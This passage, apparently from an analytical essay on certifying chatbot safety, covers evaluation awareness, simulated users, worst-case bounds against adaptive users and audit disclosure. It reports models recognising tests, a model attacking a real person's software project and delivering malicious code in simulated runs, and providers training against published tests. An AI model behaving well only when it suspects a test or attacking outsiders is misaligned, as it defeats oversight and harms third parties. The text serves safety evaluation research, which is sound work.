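The model's factors cancel because the same model gives the same probabilities after the same text. They still cancel if the model can recognize tests, but simulated conversations may then contain cues that real ones lack. Suppose a chatbot turns harmful in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 95% of simulated conversations and 5% of real ones as tests, the violation rate is 0.05% in the audit and 0.95% in deployment, which is 19 times as high.

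Models other than GPT-5.2 can also recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family outscored the older ones.

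Starting from real conversations removes some cues but can leave others. In the same study, models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference persisted after the tested model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. An auditor who replays another company's logs may therefore give the model a history that seems artificial to it.

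A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that test prompts and real ones produced distinguishable activations in six open models. But on a set of test prompts, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognized a test. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested is therefore not enough to rule the problem out.

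In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published that October, reports how eight models behaved in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so in at most 1%. But the newer models were much more likely to consider that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing such tests.

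A model that believes its surroundings are simulated can also look worse, because it may do things it would avoid if it expected real consequences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. But testers should not dismiss such results, because in July Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated. These were long agent tasks, and nobody has shown that the rates apply to ordinary chats.

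Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites one study in which stated awareness had little effect, and another in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between settings. A gap of one percentage point is ten times a violation limit of 0.1%, though it may seem small on an ordinary benchmark.

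### What validation would be enough

Defenders of simulation can reply that a written assumption about users is better than a hidden one. Anyone can read a published list of personas, point out who is missing and change the proportions. Suppose users in crisis make up 0.2% of simulated users and 5% of their conversations turn harmful, compared with 0.01% for everyone else. The overall estimated rate of harm is 0.02%. If a charity shows that 1% of real users are in crisis, a critic can recalculate the estimate as 0.06% without running another conversation.

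Openness also brings in people with relevant expertise. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviews two developers of simulated psychiatric patients, Monperrus and Stenqvist, who want clinicians to examine and debate the scoring criteria. The developers plan to compare the scores with clinicians' judgments, test the system on cases with known outcomes, and look for replies that exploit the scoring. They acknowledge that clinicians have not yet validated the simulations.

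This is a good argument for publishing the user model, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate. A persona's prompt also does not fully specify the distribution of user messages, because the messages depend on the language model that generates them. Huang could not fix the versions of the simulators, which ran through outside services. An open-weight simulator with recorded settings would avoid this problem.

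The amount of validation needed depends on the claim. Certifying that a model is dangerous requires only evidence that real users have conversations like the simulated ones often enough to matter, but claiming that it is safe requires at least four checks.

1. *People in the same role.* Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The conversations used to improve the simulator must be different from those used to check it.
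2. *Reactions after the same history.* The tester should compare what real and simulated users do next, especially after a refusal, and report the results separately for the groups most at risk.
3. *Recognition by the model.* Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, produced test runs that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. A conversational audit could adopt the same standard and also examine activations where the model is open.
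4. *Prediction of real violations.* The tester should publish predicted rates before release and compare them with the rates in deployment.

The fourth check is the most convincing, but for rare harm it takes as many real conversations as measuring the real rate directly. Confirming a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 real conversations without a violation, and with those in hand the simulator is no longer needed for that limit. Simulation is therefore useful only if its accuracy on earlier releases or more common violations carries over to new releases or rarer violations.

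An auditor who allows for a fivefold error, the upper end of the usual range in OpenAI's predictions, must show a failure rate below 0.02% in the test to support a limit of 0.1% in deployment. That takes about 15,000 conversations without a failure, or about 63,000 if the auditor allows for OpenAI's largest error, a factor of 21. The certificate should state the factor used and the evidence for it. Even a well-supported factor describes ordinary use, and it can be too small for someone who deliberately looks for the messages that a realistic simulator almost never writes.

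## Whether a guarantee holds against a user who adapts

A user looking for a harmful reply chooses each message after reading the last reply, rather than drawing messages from a distribution, so a guarantee against them has to hold for every way of choosing. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the user picks each message and the language model's reply is random. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a virus spreading through a computer network. If the virus moves at random, the process is a Markov chain and each computer has a single probability of infection. If the virus can choose its next target, that probability may be close to one or zero depending on its choices, and the Markov chain shows neither extreme.

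### The worst case over user policies

A user policy π is a rule that picks the next message, or gives probabilities for it, from the conversation so far. Fixing π turns the decision process into a Markov chain with a violation probability p_π. The worst-case violation probability is the supremum (the smallest upper limit) of these values:

p* = sup_π p_π.

If the number of turns and the length of each message are limited, the user has finitely many policies that never randomize, and one of them attains the maximum violation probability, p*. A randomized policy cannot exceed p*, because its violation probability is a weighted average of the violation probabilities of the policies it chooses among.

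A small example shows what a user gains by reading the replies. After a fixed opening message, the chatbot's reply is open in 30% of conversations and guarded in 70%. The user then sends message A or B, and the table gives the chance that the next reply is harmful.

| First reply | Harm after A | Harm after B |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 40% | 5% |
| Guarded | 1% | 10% |

A user who always sends A succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 12.7%, and a user who always sends B succeeds with probability 8.5%. A user who sends A after an open reply and B after a guarded one succeeds with probability 0.12 + 0.07 = 19%, which is the worst case. A tester who picks A or B by tossing a coin would measure a success rate of 10.6%.

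Real conversations allow far too many policies to compare in this way. Even if the user had only two possible messages at each turn and the chatbot two possible replies, a ten-turn conversation would have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations in which the user might have to choose. That gives 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸.

### Why sampling bounds the worst case only from below

Suppose a tester samples conversations under one policy π and computes a sound interval from L to U for p_π. By definition p_π ≤ p*, so L ≤ p* whenever L ≤ p_π. L is therefore a lower bound on the worst case at the same confidence level. The interval gives no upper bound on the worst case, because another policy may succeed with probability greater than U.

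Suppose a chatbot is harmful only after one particular sequence of five messages, with 100 messages to choose from at each turn. A tester who chooses at random finds the sequence on average once in ten billion conversations, while a user who knows it succeeds every time. The tester's records would almost certainly look the same if the chatbot had no such flaw, so no calculation from them can show that p* is below 1.

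Sampling many strategies does not remove the problem. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) prove that sampled strategies give sound bounds on one side. They explain that sampling cannot give sound bounds on the other side, because any sample may have missed the best strategy. A tester who knew how likely the sampler was to find the best strategy could conclude more, but working out that likelihood essentially means solving the original problem.

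An "adaptive" test distribution has the same limitation. C3LLM's adaptive sampler changes its weights after a refusal, but by a rule fixed in advance, so it is still a single policy. Reacting to replies may make its attacks succeed more often, which would raise the lower bound, but the bound still does not cover attackers who react differently.

### Retries

The simplest way to adapt is to try again. If each conversation independently has a violation probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a violation probability of about one in 100,000 per conversation, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 298,000 test conversations without a violation.

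This calculation assumes that every attempt carries the same risk and that the user learns nothing from failure. If the 0.001 is an average over users because one in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest never do, retrying doesn't help the rest. A user who learns which wordings come closer to working may have a better than 63% chance of succeeding.

A worst-case bound covers both possibilities. If p* is at most 0.001 for every new conversation, whatever happened in earlier ones, nobody can exceed 63% in 1,000 attempts, however cleverly they use what they have learned. An average of 0.001 over a test distribution gives no such limit. (If the product carries memories from one conversation to the next, p* has to allow for those too.)

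### The cost of a finite list of policies

A tester could also write down a list of policies and test each one. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, and the tester wants to show that each has a risk below 1%, with 95% confidence in all these statements at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one statement is wrong is at most the sum of the separate error chances, so each policy gets an allowance of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The clean-record formula then gives

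n ≥ ln 0.00005 / ln 0.99, or 986 conversations per policy.

That is nearly a million conversations in all. If the tests of different policies are independent, the sharper Šidák correction can be used, but it only reduces the number per policy to 983.

A tester who will issue a certificate only if all 1,000 policies have clean records needs only 299 conversations per policy. If the certificate is false, at least one policy has a risk of 1% or more, and that policy has at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Reporting on policies one by one requires more conversations per policy, because if all 1,000 had a risk of exactly 1%, about 50 would pass a test of 299 conversations by chance.

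Chance also distorts the search for the most dangerous policy. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that with enough policies and no correction, the highest estimate tends toward 1, whatever the true values. With their corrected formula, estimating the risks of all 1,000 policies to within ±0.05 at 95% confidence takes 2,115 conversations per policy instead of 738. Choosing the worst-looking policy from one sample and then estimating its risk from a fresh one takes fewer conversations, because the second estimate needs no correction.

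The test is also very hard to pass because it allows no violations. Even if the risk of a violation were one in a million per conversation under every policy, 986,000 conversations would include at least one violation 63% of the time.

The result covers the listed policies and users who pick one of them at random at the start, but not users who switch between them. In the example above, if the list contains "always A" and "always B", the highest risk is 12.7%. A user who chooses between the same two messages after reading the reply raises the risk to 19%.

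### Sampling schedulers

Statistical model checking includes methods for decision processes, where researchers usually call a policy a scheduler or strategy. Legay and colleagues introduced a way to sample policies without storing them.

1. The tester draws a random integer, which identifies one policy.
2. Each time the policy has to choose, the program combines the integer with the history so far and converts the result into a scrambled number called a hash. The hash determines the choice, so the same integer and history always lead to the same action.
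3. The tester runs many simulations with that integer, estimates the violation probability, and repeats the process with other integers.

D'Argenio and colleagues improved the search in 2014. Their method uses some of its simulations for a rough survey of the policies, then repeatedly discards the less successful half and gives that half's share of the simulations to the rest. In a model of a wireless network, the method took 1.2 million simulations per data point, compared with about 270 million for simple sampling.

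The chance of detecting a dangerous policy depends heavily on how the tester divides the budget. Suppose one policy in 10,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous policy succeeds in 5% of conversations. With a million conversations, testing 1,000 policies 1,000 times each has about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. Testing 50,000 policies 20 times each has a 96% chance of revealing at least one violation by a dangerous policy.

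If dangerous policies are much rarer than that, the search will probably not find them. In one of the 2014 case studies, the estimates differed from the true extremes by more than the stated margin. D'Argenio and colleagues say that when their search finds no policy above a threshold, the confidence level has no bearing on whether one exists. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, also describe the bounds from this method as one-sided.

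Hashing full chat transcripts also makes each sampled policy choose, in effect, at random, because changing one word of the history changes the hash and full histories almost never repeat. In the example, if the chatbot words its open and guarded replies in thousands of ways, nearly every sampled policy would succeed about 10.6% of the time, like the coin toss. The tester could instead hash a summary of the history. If the summary records only "open" or "guarded", there are four possible policies, and one sample in four will be the worst. But the search would then miss any policy that depends on details the summary leaves out.

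### Learning methods with guarantees on both sides

Other methods do give upper bounds on the worst case. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents one that builds a model of the system while sampling it. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning close to the true value with a stated confidence.) The method counts how often each action leads from one state to another, computes intervals for the transition probabilities, and uses these to derive lower and upper bounds on p*. It then explores the actions that look most promising and stops when the bounds are close enough.

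The upper bound is valid because it starts at 1 and falls only as evidence accumulates, so an untried action is treated as if it might always succeed. Ashok and colleagues report reasonably precise results within minutes on many standard models. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee would have had to simulate even a 12-state system for longer than the age of the universe before its first update.

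In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues made this approach more efficient with confidence sequences. They divide the error allowance among all state-action pairs and run a separate confidence sequence for each, so they can update the bounds on p* after every sample. The best variant directly tests the average value of the next state, which is the quantity needed to compute p*, instead of estimating each transition probability.

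The next table compares the conditions for these guarantees with a conversation.

| Condition | In a conversation |
|---|---|
| The tester can sample repeatedly from a finite set of states | The number of full histories is finite but enormous, and they almost never repeat |
| The tester knows every available action | The user can type anything |
| The tester knows which states can follow each action, or a minimum probability for every possible transition | A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ |
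| The tester can see the current state | The text is visible, but stored memories and hidden instructions may not be |
| The tester can return to the starting state | Usually possible with a new test account |

The minimum transition probability matters mainly for properties without a time limit, where even a very rare transition may eventually occur. Conversational properties have a finite horizon, and Meggendorfer and colleagues note that this makes guarantees much easier to derive. Unknown actions are a more serious problem. Kueffner and colleagues point out that a single action the tester has not seen can completely change the worst-case value, which rules out any guarantee of this kind.

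Ashok and colleagues also assume that the tester can choose the adversary's actions or that the adversary plays fairly, because otherwise the adversary could hold back its best strategy during the test. This assumption holds in a laboratory, where the tester writes the user's messages. With logs or live traffic, it fails if an attacker behaves well until the audit is over.

A tester could try to meet the conditions by simplifying the conversation. Suppose the tester sorts all histories into eight states and all user messages into 20 types, which makes 160 combinations. If the chatbot gives 2,995 replies for each combination, about 479,000 in all, and every reply is harmless, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per turn is below 0.1% for each combination. The risk over ten turns is then below 1%, no matter how the user chooses among the 20 types. This bound covers more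 than 20⁸ (25.6 billion) policies, but it requires fewer conversations than the union bound required for a list of 1,000 policies.

But the bound holds only if no history within a state and no wording within a type is more dangerous than the ones the tester sampled, and a user who adapts looks for more dangerous ones.

### Liu and colleagues' worst-case bounds

Liu and colleagues apply the worst-case approach directly to language models. They represent the conversation so far by its embedding and divide the possible embeddings into safe and unsafe regions. The quantity to certify is the lowest probability, over all allowed user policies, that k turns in a row stay safe. This equals 1 − p* for a horizon of k turns.

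The simplest bound multiplies the single-turn guarantees to give pᵏ for k turns, where p is the lowest probability, over all safe states and allowed messages, that one turn stays safe. It holds even for users who read every reply and adapt. With p = 0.95, the guarantee stays above 0.9 for only two turns, and falls to 0.60 for ten turns and 0.08 for fifty. To guarantee 99% safety over ten turns, p must be about 0.999.

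Liu and colleagues prove in the same paper that p alone cannot give a better bound. They construct a system in which each turn is safe with probability exactly p, independently of everything else, so k turns are all safe with probability exactly pᵏ. A better guarantee needs more information about the chatbot, and they propose two kinds.

The first is a division of conversations into modes, which are clusters of similar embeddings. In their example, this grouping raised the bound over 20 turns from 0.12 to 0.24. A turn that stays within a mode is safe with probability at least 0.98, and a turn that changes mode is safe with probability at least 0.7. The mode changes three times, so the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24.

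This improvement depends on the limit of three changes. If changing mode makes the chatbot vulnerable, an adversarial user will do it as often as possible. The general theorem allows for this by assuming the worst sequence of modes the system permits. With 20 changes, the bound is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%.

The second proposal, safety persistence, uses the margin of a safe state, which is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A chatbot has persistence β if, from every safe state and under every allowed user policy, the next state is safe and keeps a fixed share of the margin with probability at least β. Liu and colleagues prove that k turns are then all safe with probability at least βᵏ, and also at least 1 − k(1 − β). With β = 0.98, the second formula gives a probability of at least 90% that five turns are all safe.

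The paper presents βᵏ as an improvement on pᵏ when β is greater than p, but under its own definitions β cannot exceed p. Persistence requires the next state to be safe and to keep enough margin, so it cannot be more probable than safety alone. For LLaMA-2, the paper estimates β at 0.79 and p at 0.78, a difference that can only come from the estimation. Even if β could be higher than p, βᵏ would still shrink exponentially with the length of the conversation.

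The bound that combines modes with persistence has a similar problem. Its formula multiplies the mode bound by a factor of at most 1 for each change of mode, so the combined bound cannot exceed the mode bound. Yet the paper reports 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the mode bound over five turns.

### The experiments on six models

Liu and colleagues computed the combined bound for six models from 2023 and 2024, using 150 harmful requests and four modes. They compared the bound with the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe as a script moved gradually from harmless questions to a harmful request.

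| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

For LLaMA-2, the certified value fell to 2% at 20 turns, although 22% of the test conversations were still entirely safe. Even if all the bounds were correct, none would be high enough to certify safety. The best one, for GPT-4o over five turns, allows harm in up to 45% of conversations.

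Observed safety was higher than the certified value in every case, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the guarantee holds in practice. A result below the certified value would have refuted the guarantee, but a moderate attack's failure to produce one is only weak confirmation, because safety could be lower in the worst case. The attack script also followed fixed templates and did not react to the replies, so the experiments did not test a user who adapts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the script is weaker than the adaptive attack on which they modeled it. They also cite an automated multi-turn attack that succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against leading models, although that attack is not limited to the small edits their guarantee covers.

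That limit of five character edits to a reference message is narrow for a human attacker, but a 50-character message with 100 possible characters in each position still has about 2 × 10¹⁶ variants with exactly five substitutions. The theorems require a minimum over all allowed messages and all safe states, but Liu and colleagues estimate safety from 100 randomly edited prompts per mode, and persistence from 100 sampled pairs of a state and a message. For persistence, they use the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, which accounts only for sampling error in an average.

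Average safety can be high even when worst-case safety is zero. Suppose one allowed edit in 1,000 always produces a harmful reply and the others never do. Average safety is then 99.9%, and a random sample of 100 edits has about a 90% chance of missing every harmful one. But a user who finds one of the harmful edits can get a harmful reply every time, so worst-case safety is zero.

The modes have a related weakness, since they come from 500 safe conversations that, as Liu and colleagues note, may not cover the kinds an attacker would bring about. The theorem that multiplies single-turn guarantees is correct, but the experiments do not establish those guarantees. The certified values in the table are therefore estimates of the models' safety under random edits, not lower bounds on their safety against an adversary.

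### Certificates against a named attacker

Defenders of certification can reply that no one expects other security products to stop every conceivable attacker. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with specified tools, and buyers find this useful although better tools exist. A chatbot certificate could similarly name an attacker, such as a published program that writes the user's messages, and state how many turns and attempts it is allowed.

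Statistical model checking suits tests against a named attacker because such an attacker is a single policy, however elaborate. The tester can treat a whole campaign as one run. Suppose the attacker gets up to 1,000 attempts and may use everything it learns from one attempt in the next. If 299 independent campaigns all fail, the chance that a campaign succeeds is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes up to 299,000 conversations, about as many as the calculation for independent retries requires, but it doesn't assume that attempts are independent. The campaigns must be independent, so the tester has to reset both the attacker's memory and the chatbot's between them.

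The attacker can train against the chatbot before the test, as long as the tester then freezes the attacker's program and uses fresh campaigns for the certificate. If the attacker succeeds often, the result is also a lower bound on the worst case among all attackers with the same access and budget. D'Argenio and colleagues call such one-sided bounds "already useful", and a developer can use them to check whether a new version of the chatbot resists the same attacker better than the old one.

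I find this reply convincing for comparing products and for ruling out known, automated attacks.

The certificate is weaker as a claim about safety in general, because a person who combines the attack program's methods with their own ideas is following a different policy. When someone publishes a stronger attacker, the old certificate remains true, but the tester has to run new campaigns to find out how well the chatbot resists it.

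## What an outside auditor could verify

If a certificate names a published attack program, anyone who can reach the chatbot can run new campaigns and compare the results. Their transcripts will differ from the first auditor's because the replies are random, so repeating an audit means drawing a new sample from the same conversation distribution. Suppose the first auditor found no violations in 2,995 conversations, which supports a limit of 0.1%, and a second finds four in another 2,995. This result is consistent with the certificate, since a chatbot with a risk of exactly 0.1% would produce four or more violations about 35% of the time. It would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time, so that result would reject the limit at the usual 5% level.

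### What the first auditor has to disclose

The comparison works only if both auditors test the same thing in the same way.

| What to fix and disclose | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), filters and sampling settings | The second auditor may test a different product |
| The user model as code that others can run, with the version and settings of any language model it uses | Two programs that fit the same description may sample different conversations |
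| The property and the judge | Nobody knows what counted as a violation |
| The stopping rule | Readers cannot tell a planned sample from one that ended at a lucky moment |
| Every run, including abandoned ones | The auditor can leave out the failures |
| The transcripts | Nobody can check the judge's labels |

A Lumos program would meet most of the second requirement, although the auditor would also have to publish the outside code it calls.

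Abandoned runs are easy to overlook. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of failing in each conversation, and its developer commissions five audits of 299 conversations each and publishes only one that found no failures. Each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the chatbot, so the chance that at least one does is more than one in five. Medical researchers address this problem by registering clinical trials before they begin, and auditors could do the same.

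Individual conversations can also go missing. If 20 out of 3,000 end in a software error, and the auditor drops them and finds no violations in the rest, the calculated upper limit on the violation rate is 0.1%. If all 20 would have been violations, the limit should be just under 1%.

Some transcripts will contain instructions too dangerous to publish. The auditor can instead publish a hash of each one, which would reveal any later edit, and show the text in confidence to other auditors. Those auditors can then recheck the labels, much as SpecGuard's records let someone replay an alarm. But a spot check reliably detects only high error rates. If reviewers reread 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the judge passed and find no violations, they can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the transcripts it passed contain violations. To support a limit of 0.1% without relying on the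 judge, they would have to reread all 2,995 transcripts.

### Many intervals at once

C3LLM gives 272 intervals for each model, one for every combination of 68 scenarios and four distributions. Each interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value, so on average at most about 14 of the 272 will miss, and nobody can tell which ones.

This becomes a serious problem when someone picks out the most flattering result. Suppose the true risk is 10% in every combination. A sample of 50 conversations then has a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of being clean, but with 272 independent samples there is a 75% chance that at least one is clean. The developer could advertise an upper bound of 7.1% for that combination, even though its true risk is 10%.

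To have 95% confidence in all 272 intervals at once, the tester divides the 5% error allowance by 272 and gives half of each share to the upper end of the interval. That half is about 0.000092, so the upper bound after 50 clean conversations becomes

1 − 0.000092^(1/50) ≈ 17%.

Getting back to 7.1% takes 126 conversations per combination, or 34,272 per model instead of 13,600. A tester can avoid the correction by naming one main property before the audit and treating the other results as leads for further testing.

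The median bounds in C3LLM describe only a typical scenario, so they are not a confidence interval for a model's average risk. Suppose a chatbot never fails in 21 of 40 scenarios and fails half the time in the other 19. The median upper bound is 7.1%, while the average risk is almost 24%. Repeating the test would give nearly the same upper bound every time, still far below the average risk.

If the tester wants the average across the 40 scenarios, they can pool all 2,000 conversations. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result that extends the Okamoto bound to trials with different probabilities, gives a margin of about ±3 percentage points at 95% confidence. This average gives every scenario the same weight, however rare it is in real use.

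### When the provider changes the product

A provider can replace the model, edit the system prompt or loosen a filter without renaming the product. The certificate still holds for the old version, but users are now talking to a new one.

An outside auditor can look for such changes by repeating a small test. If an update raises the risk of a violation from 0.1% to 1% per conversation, there is a 95% chance that 299 new conversations will include at least one. If the risk only doubles, the chance is 45%, compared with 26% if nothing has changed. A small test will therefore usually detect a large increase but often miss a small one, and a single violation is only a reason to test further.

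Cryptography offers a more direct check of the model itself. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the computing overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, proving every reply in an audit of 2,995 conversations would take about as much computing as 210,000 to 285,000 ordinary conversations.

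After release, occasional proofs of which model produced a reply might be enough. If a provider secretly used another model for one reply in ten and had to provide proofs for 30 randomly chosen replies, it would be caught with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. This works only if the provider cannot know in advance which replies will be chosen. A proof about the model also does not show that the filters and system prompt are the same, so the provider would have to commit to those separately.

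An expiry rule sets in advance when a certificate ends. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. For a conversational certificate, the scope could end when the provider changes anything in the first row of the disclosure table, when violations in live traffic exceed a stated rate, or after six months. The time limit is useful because users change even when the product doesn't.

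Strict expiry might lead a provider to delay a safety fix to keep its certificate. This is a minor concern for a limit of 0.1%, where a new audit costs a few hundred dollars, but a serious one for a limit of one in a million.

### When the provider trains against the test

Publishing the user model lets others repeat the audit, but it also lets the provider train on it. Each C3LLM scenario has only 100 questions, so the provider could teach a chatbot to refuse those 100 and leave its answers to other questions unchanged. The violation probability under the published distribution would fall, and a new certificate would be correct, but the certificate would be little evidence of how the chatbot responds to people who word their requests differently.

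One defense is for the auditor to sample new conversations after the provider has fixed the version, so that the provider cannot have trained on those exact conversations. But the provider may still have trained on the 100 questions that every new C3LLM sequence reuses.

Fresh draws also don't stop a provider from submitting new versions until one passes. If 20 versions each have a risk of 1% and are each tested on 299 new conversations, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 versions fixes this, but each version then needs 597 conversations.

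To test whether a chatbot was trained on the published questions, the auditor can keep a second user model secret. The auditor could write 200 questions per scenario, publish a random 100 and keep the rest secret. If the chatbot then has no violations in 2,995 conversations built from the published questions but 30 in the same number built from the secret ones, it was probably trained on the published questions, because the questions were split at random. The auditor should publish a hash of the secret questions before the audit and the questions themselves afterwards, so that others can check that nobody changed them.

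A held-back user model works for about one audit, because the provider receives every message the auditor sends and can add the secret questions to its next training run. The auditor can avoid this by running the language model on computers that the provider cannot monitor.

### The Singapore pilot

One published audit applied statistical model checking to a multi-turn chatbot. It was part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the pilot paired organizations that had deployed AI applications with specialist testing firms. One of these firms, Verify AI (not to be confused with the foundation), tested a road-safety chatbot on the website of an unnamed multinational insurer.

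In the AI Verify Foundation's case study, the insurer's chatbot drew its answers from a public document of about 200 pages, accepted messages of up to 300 characters and stopped answering after ten consecutive queries. Verify AI saw only the chatbot's replies, without token probabilities, and didn't know the version of the underlying model or the details of the insurer's filters. The tests took place in a staging environment, a copy of the product set apart for testing. Because of the ten-query limit, a certificate for a property with a horizon of ten turns would cover a whole conversation.

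The study lists 10,000 harmless queries, 100,000 on related topics outside the document and 50,000 adversarial ones. These total 160,000, although another passage gives the total as "several hundred thousand". Language models judged nearly all the results, and people helped to calibrate the judging. The work took Verify AI about 38 hours and cost less than £1,000 in fees for commercial models, so price is no obstacle to audits of this size.

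According to the study, Verify AI used statistical model checking to build "provable confidence" in the results and formal proofs that its evaluation was statistically correct. But the study only asserts this guarantee, giving no formal property, interval, confidence level or failure rate. It also reports that hallucinations (invented facts) were frequent and that the refusal rate was concerning, without giving either figure.

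Readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the attack success rate from the number of queries. If 50,000 independent adversarial queries had all failed, the success rate per query would be below 0.006% with 95% confidence. But the study doesn't report how many succeeded, and the queries were not independent because Verify AI used earlier replies to design later attacks. The model version is also unknown, so another auditor could not tell whether a later test covered the same product.

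The pilot became a permanent program in July 2025. The OECD says each engagement lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, which would be a natural place to require the missing figures.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Verify AI worked almost entirely from the outside. In late 2026, two leading developers began to give assessors inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that the team has six members, that it has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work.

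METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter. The assessors shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The assessment concerned the speed of AI research, where details might help competitors. Similar redactions to a conversational certificate could remove the counts and transcripts that others would need to check the bound.

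OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models, selected alignment tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

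Apollo Research, a safety lab, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the publication rules quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

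OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

These assessments mostly cover models during training and internal use rather than public conversations, but the same kind of access would help verify several rows of the disclosure table. An assessor inside the company can look for abandoned runs, compare the tested version with the released one and read the filters' settings. The public then has to trust the assessor's findings, whereas outsiders can check a published test themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, similarly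 said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

Outside testing also depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

### Safety cases, laws and standards

A conversational certificate could serve as one piece of evidence in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines are organized around technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations rather than a bound on a failure rate.

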